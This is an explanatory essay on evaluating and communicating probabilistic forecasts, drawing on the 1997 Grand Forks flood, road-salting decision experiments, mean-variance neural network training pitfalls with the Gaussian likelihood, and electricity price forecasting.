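*Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value* (Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull, 2025) explains that ranking forecasts by a proper score and ranking them by the value of the resulting decisions both put a perfect forecast first, but can put two imperfect forecasts in opposite orders.

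The example with a true standard deviation of 30 shows such a reversal. An overconfident forecast with a standard deviation of 10 has an expected Gaussian NLL of 6.8 without the constant, while a vague forecast with a standard deviation of 90 scores better, at 4.6. But with Cu = 9, orders based on the vague forecast cost 115, against 79 for the overconfident one. The expected CRPS agrees with the costs here, at 24.9 for the vague forecast and 19.6 for the overconfident one. If each shortage cost 99 instead of 9, orders based on the vague forecast would cost 209 against 400, and the NLL would give the right ranking. A shop that knows its costs should therefore compare models on those costs, or on the pinball loss at its critical ratio.

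Two forecasters with nearly the same score at every stage can still lead to different profits if the seller revises its order as new forecasts arrive. Van Belle and colleagues simulated a seller who could order three, two and one periods ahead, and who paid extra for late additions and cancellations. Two forecasters made equally large errors that shrank over time. The stable one's forecasts stayed on the same side of the truth, while the unstable one's swung from side to side, so the seller added units and then paid to cancel them. Their average CRPS values were almost identical, at 2.91 three periods ahead, about 1.43 two periods ahead and 0.83 one period ahead.

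| Selling price and ordering strategy | Profit with unstable forecasts | Profit with stable forecasts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price 10, best quantile each time | 162.46 | 163.81 | 0.8% |
| Price 10, median first, best quantile last | 162.40 | 164.41 | 1.2% |
| Price 5, best quantile each time | 63.61 | 64.96 | 2.1% |
| Price 5, median first, best quantile last | 63.21 | 65.39 | 3.5% |

The simulation isolates the effect of stability, but the size of that effect depends on the adjustment costs that Van Belle and colleagues chose. A seller who waited for the last forecast before ordering made the same profit with either forecaster, but that profit was 7% to 20% lower than from ordering the best quantile each time, because the late price was higher. With stable forecasts, the most profitable strategy was to order the median at the first two dates and switch to the profit-maximising quantile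 at the last.

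## The 1997 Grand Forks flood: how people use a number and a range

Grand Forks, a city on the Red River in North Dakota, had only one chance to prepare for the flood of spring 1997, unlike a shop that can order more the week after it orders too little. For weeks, the US National Weather Service had forecast a crest of 49 feet, but the river rose to about 54.

The flood forced 50,000 people to leave their homes in Grand Forks and East Grand Forks, across the river in Minnesota, according to MPR News' *Flood forecasting improves after 1997 disaster* (2007). The National Weather Service's *Executive Summary* of its review estimates the total damage at about $4 billion, $3.6 billion of it in and around the two cities. Nobody died as a direct result of the flooding.

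### What the outlook meant

On 27 February, the National Weather Service published forecasts that the river at East Grand Forks would crest at 47.5 feet with no further rain or snow, and at 49 feet with a normal amount. Its *Forecasting Methodology* explains that hydrologists twice ran a river model 60 days ahead from the current snowpack, assuming a normal spring warm-up both times and changing only the precipitation. They did not run a case with above-normal precipitation.

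The higher figure was roughly a median, since the river had reached or passed it in six of the 12 outlooks from 1980 to 1997. The two figures were therefore not the ends of a range. Even someone who understood this had only the information that a model trained on MAE could have provided, which is an estimate of the median.

The Weather Service's records showed how far off the figure might be. This table compares the higher figure for East Grand Forks with the crest that followed.

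| Year | Outlook (feet) | Crest (feet) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 31.0 | 31.0 | 0.0 |
| 1982 | 42.0 | 37.1 | −4.9 |
| 1984 | 36.0 | 38.2 | +2.2 |
| 1985 | 35.0 | 25.8 | −9.2 |
| 1986 | 39.0 | 37.9 | −1.1 |
| 1987 | 34.0 | 33.1 | −0.9 |
| 1989 | 40.0 | 44.3 | +4.3 |
| 1993 | 37.5 | 35.6 | −1.9 |
| 1994 | 42.0 | 33.0 | −9.0 |
| 1995 | 37.0 | 37.8 | +0.8 |
| 1996 | 44.5 | 45.8 | +1.3 |
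| 1997 | 49.0 | 54.3 | +5.3 |

The average error before 1997 was 3.2 feet. A forecaster could have added each of the 11 earlier differences to the 49-foot forecast, just as a shop can add past errors to a demand forecast. This gives 11 possible crests from 39.8 to 53.3 feet, two of them above 51. Eleven cases are too few for a precise probability, but they show that the river could easily pass 49 feet.

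Even the highest of these crests is a foot too low, because much of the 1997 error came from a problem that had not appeared in earlier floods. Hydrologists forecast a river's flow and then convert it to a height using a rating curve, which they fit to past measurements. In April 1997 the forecast flow was beyond the end of the curve, so their software extrapolated.

A later analysis found that this method put the river about 3.8 feet too low. It attributed 2.0 feet of the error to the river's very gentle slope, which lets the same flow produce different heights, and 0.8 feet to bridges. The remaining foot came from an early peak in the flow that the model missed and from unexplained effects. The error reflected epistemic uncertainty, which a forecast that varied only the weather would have left out.

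### How people read the 49-foot figure

The policy researcher Roger Pielke Jr. studied how local officials used the outlook, and his *Who decides?* (1999) examined who was responsible for the decisions that followed. *El Niño Policy Issues*, a page of the online textbook Oceanography in the 21st Century, quotes his analysis of interviews with decision-makers in May 1997. Some thought the crest would fall between 47.5 and 49 feet, while others took 49 feet as the maximum or the exact height. Those who allowed for error estimated it at anywhere from 1 to 6 feet, and they could not have determined from the outlook who was right. On 8 April the Grand Forks Herald wrote that experts were still forecasting "a maximum 49-foot crest".

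The National Weather Service's *Service Delivery*, another chapter of the review, partly attributes this false sense of precision to repetition. The Weather Service published the same 49-foot figure, which assumed normal precipitation, three times in February and March. It kept citing the figure after a blizzard on 5 and 6 April brought another one to three inches of precipitation, but stopped mentioning the assumption once precipitation had exceeded normal.

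The city had survived the previous record flood, which reached 48.8 feet in 1979, so many people felt ready for one only 0.2 feet higher.

On 14 April the Weather Service issued its first actual forecast, for a crest of 50 feet. It raised the forecast in steps to 54 feet over the next four days. The people fighting the flood kept preparing to add "just one more foot" to the levees, until it was too late to move their resources to critical buildings and higher neighbourhoods. The levees failed when the river was between 51.6 and 53.0 feet.

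The early outlook did help the US Army Corps of Engineers obtain $8 million for flood protection before the thaw. It's unclear whether a stated range would have saved the city, because a levee built to 53.3 feet, the highest crest suggested by past forecast errors, would still have been too low. When the review team asked forecast users what they wanted, some preferred a single best estimate and others wanted probabilities. Some asked for a range but said they would use only the top of it, and some wanted a range only if it was narrow, for example two feet wide.

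### The cost-loss rule

A city deciding whether to raise a levee faces a yes-or-no version of the stock-ordering problem. Let C be the cost of protecting the city, L the loss that protection would avoid, and p the probability of a flood high enough to cause that loss. Protecting costs C whatever the river does. Not protecting has an expected cost of pL. The city should therefore protect itself if pL is greater than C, or

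p > C/L.

Forecasters call C/L the cost-loss ratio. The rule minimises average cost, so a city that especially wants to avoid a catastrophe might act at a lower probability.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the forecast crest is normally distributed with a median of 49 feet and a standard deviation of 3 feet, and the levee is 51 feet high. The levee is two thirds of a standard deviation above the median, so the chance of overtopping is 25%. If raising the levee costs $10 million and would avoid a loss of $200 million, the city should raise the levee because the chance of overtopping exceeds the cost-loss ratio of 5%. Leaving the levee alone has an expected cost of about $50 million.

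The table shows how the decision changes with the spread when the median stays at 49 feet.

| Standard deviation (feet) | Chance of passing 51 feet | If raising costs $10 million (ratio 5%) | If raising costs $60 million (ratio 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | Leave | Leave |
| 3 | 25% | Raise | Leave |
| 5 | 34% | Raise | Raise |

Someone who knew only the median and took it at face value would leave the levee alone in all six cases, which would be the wrong choice in three of them. When a flood would cost far more than protection, even a small chance of a high crest can justify action, so the decision depends on the upper tail of the distribution.

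### Testing the rule on salted roads

The rule assumes that people will act on a probability if they have one. Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, psychologists at the University of Washington, tested this with a computer game that Roulston, Bolton and colleagues had developed (*A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information*). They published the results in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012), and LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes three experiments in detail.

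Each participant managed a road maintenance company for 120 virtual winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted cost nothing unless the temperature fell to freezing, when the penalty was $6,000. The cost-loss ratio was one sixth, so participants should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17%. They saw the actual temperature after each decision and could win a few dollars by doing well.

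The first experiment split 304 participants into four groups, all of which saw a forecast of the night's low temperature. One group also saw the probability of freezing, and another saw the same information as a frequency, such as "20 out of 100 days like this". A third received advice on whether to salt, based on the 17% threshold, but didn't see the probability. For half the nights, LeClerc doubled the spread of the forecast errors but kept the temperature forecasts the same.

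The table shows how much more participants' choices cost per night, on average, than the best possible choices.

| What participants saw | Extra cost, normal errors | Extra cost, doubled errors | Trust in forecasts (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.14 |
| Temperature and advice | $127 | $459 | 2.21 |
| Temperature and probability | $91 | $355 | 2.58 |
| Temperature and frequency | $89 | $320 | 2.82 |

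Adding a probability or frequency reduced the extra cost by about a third and increased trust. But every group did worse than they would have by salting every night regardless of the forecast. With normal errors, that policy would have cost $76 more per night than the best choices. With doubled errors, it was the best policy, because the chance of freezing never fell below 26%.

These figures come only from participants who saw the more accurate forecasts first. Among those who started with the less accurate ones, the format made no significant difference to decisions or trust. Seeing bad forecasts early seems to have damaged their confidence in later ones.

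LeClerc also compared 22 pairs of nights on which salting was the right choice at both levels of error. When the errors doubled, participants who saw a probability or frequency went from salting on 64% of nights to 72%, while the other participants went from 63% to 58%. Wider errors made freezing more likely on these nights, but participants who saw only a temperature had no direct way to know that, and many apparently concluded that the forecasts were unreliable.

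Stating the probability led to worse decisions when the chance of freezing was low but still high enough to justify salting. On nights with a 17% to 23% chance, participants who saw the percentage left the roads unsalted 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only the temperature. On nights with a 10% to 16% chance, the percentage group did better, salting unnecessarily 10% of the time, compared with 30% for the temperature group. Participants in the percentage group who reported using a probability threshold gave an average of 31%, and none of them described comparing the cost of salting with the penalty. A 20% chance probably sounds small to most people, even when it is high enough to justify salting.

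A second experiment, with 169 participants, tested whether people would follow the advice more if they understood it. Explaining the mathematics did not significantly improve average costs or trust, and neither did explaining the long-run benefits. In a third experiment, with 178 participants, people who received both advice and a probability or frequency had expected costs of $1,034 to $1,054 a night, compared with $1,121 for those who saw only the temperature.

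LeClerc argues in the dissertation for combining advice with uncertainty estimates. But LeClerc and Joslyn (2011) reported in an earlier conference summary, *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, that adding advice to uncertainty estimates brought no improvement. The third experiment had no group with probabilities alone, so it can't show whether adding advice helps.

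The participants were mostly students aged about 19, and they had 120 nights of practice with immediate feedback. A city facing a record flood has no such practice or feedback, so the effects there may differ in size.

Other research also suggests that people respond sensibly to a stated spread. In two experiments reported in *Uncertain About Uncertainty* (2021), participants made more cautious decisions about cold nights when the forecast distribution was wider or the forecasters were less confident. The width had the larger effect.

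*Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts* (Ripberger et al., 2022) reviews the wider literature. Its recommendations include replacing deterministic statements with probabilities, according to *Communicating Probabilities and Risk* (Berg, 2022), a hurricane workshop presentation. The evidence is thinner for longer-range forecasts. *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures* (Craig, 2025), a review of earlier reviews, notes that researchers have rarely tested systematically how well climate services communicate uncertainty.

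### The case for a single number

LeClerc's dissertation opens with a 2013 complaint to atmospheric scientists from Major General Michael Walsh of the Army Corps of Engineers: "We need less data and more decision-level information." An engineer has to build a levee to one height, and a crew has to know whether to start work.

LeClerc cites field research in which explicit warnings from officials were the most important influence on whether people took precautions. But people don't always follow orders, and only a third of the residents interviewed from New York's most exposed zone had evacuated as Hurricane Sandy approached in 2012. In the salting experiments, unexplained advice was the closest thing to an order, and it did not significantly reduce average costs. An official can still use local costs to turn a probability into an order for a crew.

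A single number also seems harder to misunderstand than a range, but people can misread both. In *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users and the Impact of Visualizations*, Savelli and Joslyn (2013) found that some readers who saw a drawing of a temperature forecast's uncertainty interval mistook its ends for the day's high and low. *Communicating uncertainty in seasonal and interannual climate forecasts in Europe* warns that even educated people may struggle with probabilities and graphs, and may ignore or misread them. In Grand Forks, people misread "49 feet" in several ways, even though it was given without its uncertainty.

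Uncertainty can also delay decisions. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a hypothetical choice in which students who did not know whether they had passed an exam were much less likely to book a holiday than students who knew their result, and would pay to put off the decision. The salting results are mixed on this point, since stated probabilities led to more action when errors doubled but less when the risk was just above the threshold.

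In the first salting experiment, people trusted forecasts more when they included uncertainty, though some forecasters worry that admitting it will make them look incompetent. In another University of Washington experiment, summarised by PreventionWeb, false alarms made people less likely to comply with warnings, and warnings were most effective when they included a probability.

Forecasters are harder to hold accountable for a probability than for a single number. Anyone can compare a forecast of 49 feet with the crest, but a single flood cannot prove a 25% chance wrong. Judging probabilities requires checking their calibration over many forecasts. Yet the 49-foot forecast was not easy to judge either, because a river should rise above a median forecast about half the time.

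A single number also makes it unclear who is responsible for the decision. Pielke argued that the Weather Service should not determine how much risk a community faces, because that choice belongs to local officials. They can't make it properly if the forecast doesn't indicate the risk. Morss and Wahl (2007), in *An ethical analysis of hydrometeorological prediction and decision making*, examined the same flood and highlighted the trade-off between the desire for certainty and the danger of missing an event.

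### Giving the chance of crossing a threshold

Forecasters can avoid many of these problems by stating the probability of one event that matters to the user, such as "a 25% chance that the river will pass 51 feet". The user has no interval to misread, and a city can compare the probability directly with its cost-loss ratio. The forecaster still needs a good estimate of the distribution to calculate that probability.

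Knowing the chance of the river passing one height is enough to decide whether to raise a levee, but not how far to raise it. Suppose, in the invented example, that each extra foot costs $6 million and that overtopping at any height causes a loss of $200 million. With a standard deviation of 3 feet, raising the levee from 51 to 52 feet lowers the chance of overtopping from 25% to 16%, which avoids an expected loss of $19 million. The second foot avoids $13 million and the third $9 million. The fourth avoids only $5 million, which is less than it costs, so the city should add three feet. To decide this, the city needs only five percentages, the chances of the river passing 51, 52, 53, 54 and 55 feet.

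After the flood, the National Weather Service (1998) recommended that its regional forecast centre look into adding such probabilities to its outlooks. By 2009 the Red River outlook included them. MPR News' *Forecasters project major Red River flooding* (2009) reported a 50% chance that the river would reach 38.6 feet at Fargo, upstream of Grand Forks. Like the 49 feet forecast in 1997, this was a central estimate, but it now came with a stated probability.

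The change was slower for short-range forecasts. *Uncertainty in River Forecasts and Implications for Emergency Management* (Hoss, 2013) reports that local emergency managers were still receiving a single expected water level for each of the next four days. These forecasts could be several feet off and tended to be too low, especially at longer lead times.

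## Fitting experiments in which the Gaussian log-likelihood spoiled the central forecast

In the stock and flood examples, adding a spread left the central forecast unchanged. But retraining a neural network to produce a spread can change its central forecast, sometimes for the worse. Experiments published in 2022 showed how much worse the forecast can get. Most later studies found small losses of accuracy or none, and a few found gains.

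### A network with two outputs

An ordinary forecasting network converts its inputs into intermediate values, called features, and combines them into one number. In 1994, Nix and Weigend's *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression* added a second output for the variance, used an exponential function to keep it positive, and trained both outputs on the Gaussian negative log-likelihood (NLL). This is the usual design, and it is called a mean-variance network.

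Nix and Weigend gave the variance output its own extra layer of features. Many modern versions instead attach it to the features that the mean uses, according to *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2023). Training the variance then also changes those shared features.

The size and direction of each training step depend on the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as an output changes. For a single outcome y, the gradients of the Gaussian NLL are

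for the mean: (μ − y) / σ²

for the variance: (σ² − (y − μ)²) / (2σ⁴).

Over many examples, the variance output settles near the average squared error for similar inputs, whether the errors come from noise in the data or from a poor central forecast. The gradient of the Gaussian log-likelihood with respect to the predicted mean is the error divided by that variance, whereas the gradient of the squared error is proportional to the error alone.

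### How a bad fit comes to look like noise

Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, demonstrated the problem on 1,000 evenly spaced points over 12 cycles of a sine wave with a height of 0.4 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A network trained on squared error reached the best possible fit in about 100,000 updates, while the same network trained on the Gaussian NLL was still wrong after 10 million.

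The NLL network began with roughly the best straight line through the wave. Its errors averaged about 0.28, and the variance output rose to match them. Points above and below the line pushed the mean in opposite directions, so the fit did not change for a while. Eventually the network began to follow the curve at the left end, where the errors shrank towards 0.01 and the variance output shrank with them.

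This table works out the mean gradients at that stage for a typical point in each region.

| | Well-fitted point | Badly fitted point |
|---|---|---|
| Typical miss | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| Variance, once it matches the misses | 0.0001 | 0.078 |
| Size of mean gradient, squared error | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| Size of mean gradient, Gaussian NLL | 100 | 3.6 |

Under squared error, the badly fitted point has 28 times as much influence on the next step as the well-fitted one, but under the NLL it has only 1/28 as much. Further training under the NLL improves the regions that already fit well, which lowers their predicted variance and increases their influence again. Seitzer and colleagues call this a "rich get richer" effect.

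They also describe dividing by the variance as a change in the training data. It has the same effect on the mean as training on squared error with a sample that rarely includes the badly fitted points. In the sine experiment, the effective chance of drawing one of those points fell from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000.

The result is a rough line through part of the wave, with a wide band around it. The predicted spread there is about as large as the errors, so a coverage check might not reveal a problem. But the spread comes from the network's failure to learn the wave, not from noise in the data, and a user would prepare for a wide range of outcomes when the actual outcome is predictable to within about 0.01.

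Sluijterman and colleagues give a simpler example in which training can get stuck. Half of the data cluster around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and half around 5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The model has a separate variance for each half but only one mean. Squared error has a single minimum, at 3.5. The NLL has two, one near 2 with a large variance for the upper half and one near 5 with a large variance for the lower half. The second has the lower loss, but a model that starts near 2 would have to pass through higher losses to reach it.

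Nix and Weigend had warned in their original work that points with large errors early in training are "erroneously discounted" as noisy, and they trained their network in three phases to prevent this. They first trained the mean alone on squared error, then the variance with the mean frozen, and finally both on the full NLL. Sluijterman and colleagues note that popular later methods skip the first two phases.

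### Two changes to the loss

Seitzer and colleagues proposed a repair called β-NLL, which multiplies each example's loss by a power of its stated variance:

β-NLL = ⌊σ²ᵝ⌋ × [½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)].

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mark a value that training treats as a constant, so the network can't reduce the loss by changing the multiplier. The multiplier changes only the size of the steps, and the gradients are still zero at the same mean and variance as without it.

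With β = 0, this is the ordinary NLL. With β = 1, the variance cancels out of the mean gradient, leaving the same gradient as squared error, although the network still learns a variance. With β = 0.5, the mean gradient is the miss divided by the standard deviation, so both points in the table above would have a gradient of 1. On the sine wave, networks trained with β = 0.5 or β = 1 fitted the curve without difficulty.

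Another approach keeps the ordinary log-likelihood but replaces the normal distribution with Student's t, which has heavier tails. Student's t is an average of normal distributions with different variances, so it allows for uncertainty about the variance. A large miss adds much less to the loss than it would under a normal distribution, so a single outlier has less influence. But beyond a certain size, a larger miss produces a smaller gradient, which limits how strongly training corrects large misses that the network could have avoided.

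### The results on real data and simulated objects

Seitzer and colleagues tested these losses on 12 public datasets from the University of California, Irvine (UCI), and on two tasks in which the network predicts how an object will move. The table shows the root mean squared error (RMSE) for some of them. Each row has its own units.

| Task | Squared error | Gaussian NLL | β-NLL, β = 0.5 | Student's t |
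|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI energy (768 cases) | 0.92 | 2.25 | 1.12 | 2.26 |
| UCI concrete (1,030) | 4.96 | 6.08 | 5.61 | 5.82 |
| UCI naval (11,934) | 0.0004 | 0.0021 | 0.0006 | 0.0026 |
| UCI yacht (308) | 0.78 | 1.22 | 2.35 | 1.34 |
| UCI power (9,568) | 4.01 | 4.06 | 4.04 | 4.02 |
| UCI white wine (4,898) | 0.684 | 0.691 | 0.685 | 0.688 |
| Pushing an object | 0.0068 | 0.0192 | 0.0064 | 0.0155 |
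| Lifting with a robot arm | 0.00103 | 0.00163 | 0.00096 | 0.00117 |

The NLL more than doubled the error on the energy data but barely changed it on the power and wine data. Squared error was the best method, or statistically tied with the best, on all 12 UCI datasets. The plain NLL did so well on only five, and β-NLL with β = 0.5 on seven. β-NLL generally helped. The yacht data are an exception, but they contain only 308 cases, and the results varied widely between random splits.

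A worse central forecast can also worsen the score the network was trained on. On the energy data, the network trained on the plain NLL had a worse average NLL on test cases (3.22) than the one trained with β = 0.5 (2.41).

Student's t was better at describing uncertainty than at correcting the central forecast. It had the best or tied-best log-likelihood on 10 of the 12 datasets, compared with three for the plain NLL. On RMSE, it was among the best on only five datasets, no more than the plain NLL.

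In the object-pushing task, a network had to predict how far an object would move, given the positions and velocities of the object and an agent, and the agent's next command. The NLL network predicted easy cases very accurately but assigned high uncertainty to a fraction of the others. Seitzer and colleagues found that this fraction contained the physical interactions that were most important to model. A planner relying on this network would have had its worst forecasts for those interactions.

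They also trained a network to estimate distances in photographs of indoor scenes, and this time they included a baseline trained on absolute error.

| Training loss | RMSE | Average relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 0.3850 | 0.1073 |
| Squared error | 0.3776 | 0.1086 |
| Gaussian NLL | 0.3854 | 0.1094 |
| β-NLL, β = 0.5 | 0.3789 | 0.1093 |

Training with the NLL gave almost the same RMSE as training with absolute error, and about 2% worse than training with squared error. On relative error, which depends on the absolute size of each miss, the NLL was about 2% worse than absolute error. Someone switching from MAE would have lost little accuracy here, although the table doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

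### Keeping the variance away from the mean

β-NLL reduces the damage without ruling it out. Even with β = 1, the variance output can still alter the features it shares with the mean. Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, removed this influence as well. They call a mean-variance network "faithful" if its central forecasts are at least as accurate as those of the same network without the variance output.

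Their loss adds two terms. The first, half the squared error, trains the features and the mean. The second is the Gaussian NLL with the features and the mean frozen, so it trains only the variance output. The features and the mean therefore get the same updates as they would from the first term alone. If a network trained on this loss and one trained only on the first term start with the same weights and see the examples in the same order, their central forecasts are the same throughout training.

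Stirn and colleagues compared the methods on 11 UCI datasets, after rescaling the outcomes to a standard deviation of 1. On the naval data, the RMSE was 0.025 for both squared error and the faithful method, 0.159 for β = 0.5, and 0.533 for the plain NLL. The plain NLL was among the most accurate methods on one dataset, β = 0.5 on seven, and the faithful method on all 11.

The guarantee covers only the central forecast. The faithful network's spreads were usually well calibrated, but on the Boston dataset its average NLL was 17.4, against 2.0 for the network trained with plain NLL. Features learned only for the mean may also lack the information needed to predict the spread. If an input affects only the variability of the outcome, keeping it in the features does not reduce the squared error the network is trained on.

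The faithful method also rules out any improvement in the central forecast. In six tests on the effectiveness of a gene-silencing tool, β = 0.5 was among the most accurate methods every time, while the faithful method was among them only three times.

A team can also follow the 1994 recommendation and train the mean first. Sluijterman and colleagues reproduced the failure on a similar sine wave. Longer training did not help, but the network learned the wave well after a warm-up period with a fixed variance. Penalising complexity more heavily in the variance part of the network than in the mean part also worked, even without a warm-up. After a warm-up, it made no substantial difference whether they froze the mean or trained both outputs together.

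### When dividing by the variance helps

In theory, the true mean is the best central forecast under both squared error and the Gaussian NLL. The sine-wave network had stopped making useful progress before it reached the lowest possible NLL.

The theory assumes that the network can represent the true mean for every input. If it can't, the two losses lead to different fits, because squared error gives more weight to the cases with the largest misses and the NLL to those with low predicted variance. Which fit is better depends on whether the poorly fitted cases are really noisy.

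The Gaussian negative log-likelihood divides each squared error by the predicted variance, which improves the central forecast if the network has estimated the variances correctly. Suppose a forecaster estimates one average from 50 measurements with a standard deviation of 1 and 50 with a standard deviation of 10. A plain average of all 100 has a standard error of 0.71. Weighting each measurement by the inverse of its variance reduces this to 0.14. Training on squared error corresponds to the plain average, and training on the Gaussian negative log-likelihood corresponds to the weighted one.

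Nix and Weigend saw this benefit after the final phase of their training. On simulated data with uneven noise, squared error on new cases fell from 0.593 to 0.570 as a share of the total variance. The true function would have scored 0.563, so the final phase removed about three quarters of the avoidable error. On measurements of a laser's intensity, the error fell by 11%.

In the particle physics paper *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once*, Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2026) trained networks to replace a slow calculation of how likely a particle collision is to have a given outcome. They trained on 70% of 1.1 million simulated collisions, for 1,000 passes through the data. The network trained on the Gaussian NLL was more accurate than the one trained on squared error, both with noise-free data and after they had added 5% noise to every value.

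The averaging argument does not easily explain the noise-free result, because there was no noise to weight. Bahl and colleagues suggest more generally that the NLL can stabilise training. Their result at least shows that nearly noise-free data do not always lead to the sine-wave failure. Cataldo also reports more accurate time-series forecasts from a model that estimates its own spread.

### Whether the problem persists

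*Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that the problem has become less common. It compares the MAE of modern networks trained on photographs, tables and molecules. The baseline had a constant variance, so it was in effect trained on squared error.

| Task | Constant variance | Gaussian NLL | β-NLL | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
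| Age from a photograph | 4.88 | 4.86 | 4.87 | 4.88 |
| California housing | 0.308 | 0.291 | 0.304 | 0.303 |
| Release year of a song | 5.99 | 5.92 | 5.94 | 5.99 |

The plain NLL was slightly better than the baseline on all three, though it was a few per cent worse on some of the molecular properties. Jordahn and colleagues say they did not expect this. They suspect that earlier researchers stopped training when the validation NLL was at its best, which can be too early. The validation NLL may start to rise when the predicted variances become too small, even if the central forecast is still improving. Jordahn and colleagues instead chose when to stop based on the accuracy of the central forecast.

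The 2022 experiments partly fit this explanation. Seitzer and colleagues used the validation log-likelihood to choose the learning rates for the UCI tests and the final models for the object-pushing task, where the NLL did badly. They chose the distance-estimation models by relative error, and the differences there were small. But early stopping can't explain the sine-wave result, because training ran for 10 million updates.

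Network size may also matter. The UCI tests mostly used a single layer of 50 units, while Jordahn and colleagues used much larger networks. On the sine wave, larger networks and higher learning rates tended to do better under the plain NLL, although most settings still failed.

Other recent work differs on how much protection the mean needs. Fishkov and colleagues say that training the mean and variance jointly is known to be unstable. Their networks output μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²) instead of the mean and variance, so the gradients no longer involve dividing by the variance. But this version was the least accurate of the three in the noise-free physics test.

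Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CAAL*, estimate properties of air-pollution particles from very few labelled examples. They argue that a network with so few examples can reduce its NLL by inflating the variance instead of learning the mean, so they train the mean on squared error and let the variance affect the shared features only weakly.

*Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) inferred unknown quantities from simulated data. Here, by contrast, neither of the repairs tested, β-NLL with β = 1 and a loss adapted from the faithful method, appreciably changed the error of the mean, and both left the network overconfident. The overconfidence has a different cause, since it arises because the network learns its variance from errors on its own training data. The molecular models below avoid this by fitting the variance afterwards.

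### What carries over to a model trained on MAE

These experiments compare the NLL with squared error, except in the distance-estimation task. Unlike squared error, MAE has a gradient of 1 or −1 for every example, whatever the size of the error, so the well-fitted and badly fitted points on the sine wave would have equal influence.

Switching from MAE to the Laplace NLL keeps the median as the target but divides the gradient by the stated scale b. Once b matches the typical misses of 0.01 and 0.28, the gradients are 100 and 3.6, the same as under the Gaussian NLL, so the risk of neglecting badly fitted cases remains. The change in weighting is smaller, though, because the badly fitted point goes from equal influence to 28 times less, whereas switching from squared error to the Gaussian NLL takes it from 28 times more to 28 times less.

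In theory, the repairs also work for the Laplace likelihood. Multiplying each example's Laplace NLL by a frozen copy of b restores the gradient of absolute error for the median. Alternatively, a team can replace the squared error in the faithful loss with absolute error. The proof still holds, because only that part of the loss trains the features and the central forecast. The medians would then exactly match those of the old MAE model, and the new model would also forecast a spread.

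A team that trains the centre and spread together should compare the new model's MAE with the old one's on hold-out data. The average can hide neglected cases if they are rare, so it also helps to check those with the widest stated spread. If the old model predicts them well, the wide spread comes from the new model's failure to learn them, not from noise. Seitzer and colleagues made a similar comparison on the robot-arm data, using the errors of a network trained on squared error as the reference. They found that NLL training had given some examples far too little weight and had in effect never used others.

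## Electricity prices: better central forecasts, and whether they earn more

Adding an output for the spread can also improve the central forecast. Cataldo found this for electricity prices, using three existing neural networks and data from five markets. Prices are a likely place for such a gain because their uncertainty changes so much from hour to hour.

Power companies trade much of their electricity a day ahead. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies* (Hirsch and Ziel, 2026) describes the German market, where an auction at noon sets a price for each hour of the following day at the point where supply meets demand. The auction accepts the cheapest offers first. On a mild, windy night, many offers lie close to the market price, so in an invented example, an unexpected gigawatt of demand might raise it by only €1 per megawatt-hour (MWh).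 On a still winter evening, when only expensive plants are left, the same surprise might add €20. Hirsch and Ziel's forecasting model accounts for such differences by letting the spread of prices vary with fuel costs and with the demand that remains after wind and solar power.

Lipiecki and Weron (2026), in *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage*, also list daily and weekly cycles, sudden spikes and, in many markets, negative prices. Even so, many forecasters train on absolute error, the usual loss in the day-ahead studies listed in the review *Deep Learning for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026).

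### Adding a scale to three price forecasters

Cataldo's method, Halo, gives an existing network a second output for the scale of its errors and trains both outputs on the likelihood that matches the original loss. Two of the networks, TimeXer and CrossLinear, had been trained on squared error, so Cataldo switched them to the β-NLL with β = 0.5. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had trained the forecasts of the third, GCGNet, on absolute error, alongside three other terms that shape the network's internal workings. Cataldo used the Laplace likelihood for GCGNet, which keeps the median as the target.

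Before forecasting, all three networks standardise recent prices by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and they reverse this afterwards. Halo multiplies the predicted scale by the same standard deviation, so its forecast spread automatically widens after a volatile period.

The five markets were the Nordic countries, Belgium, France, Germany and PJM, a regional market in the eastern United States. The table shows average errors across them. These errors are for rescaled prices, so the percentages are more informative than the raw figures.

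| Network | MAE before | MAE after | Change | MSE before | MSE after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeXer | 0.2637 | 0.2591 | −1.7% | 0.3117 | 0.3037 | −2.6% |
| CrossLinear | 0.2686 | 0.2580 | −3.9% | 0.3095 | 0.2981 | −3.7% |
| GCGNet | 0.2843 | 0.2529 | −11.0% | 0.3440 | 0.2873 | −16.5% |

Halo improved 28 of 30 comparisons, which covered three networks, five markets and two error measures. Because both measures come from the same forecasts, it is safer to count the 15 pairs of network and market, 14 of which improved on both measures. If Halo made no difference, a result at least this favourable would occur about once in 2,000 tries. However, the pairs are not fully independent, because the networks share the same five datasets. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the size of any one improvement is uncertain.

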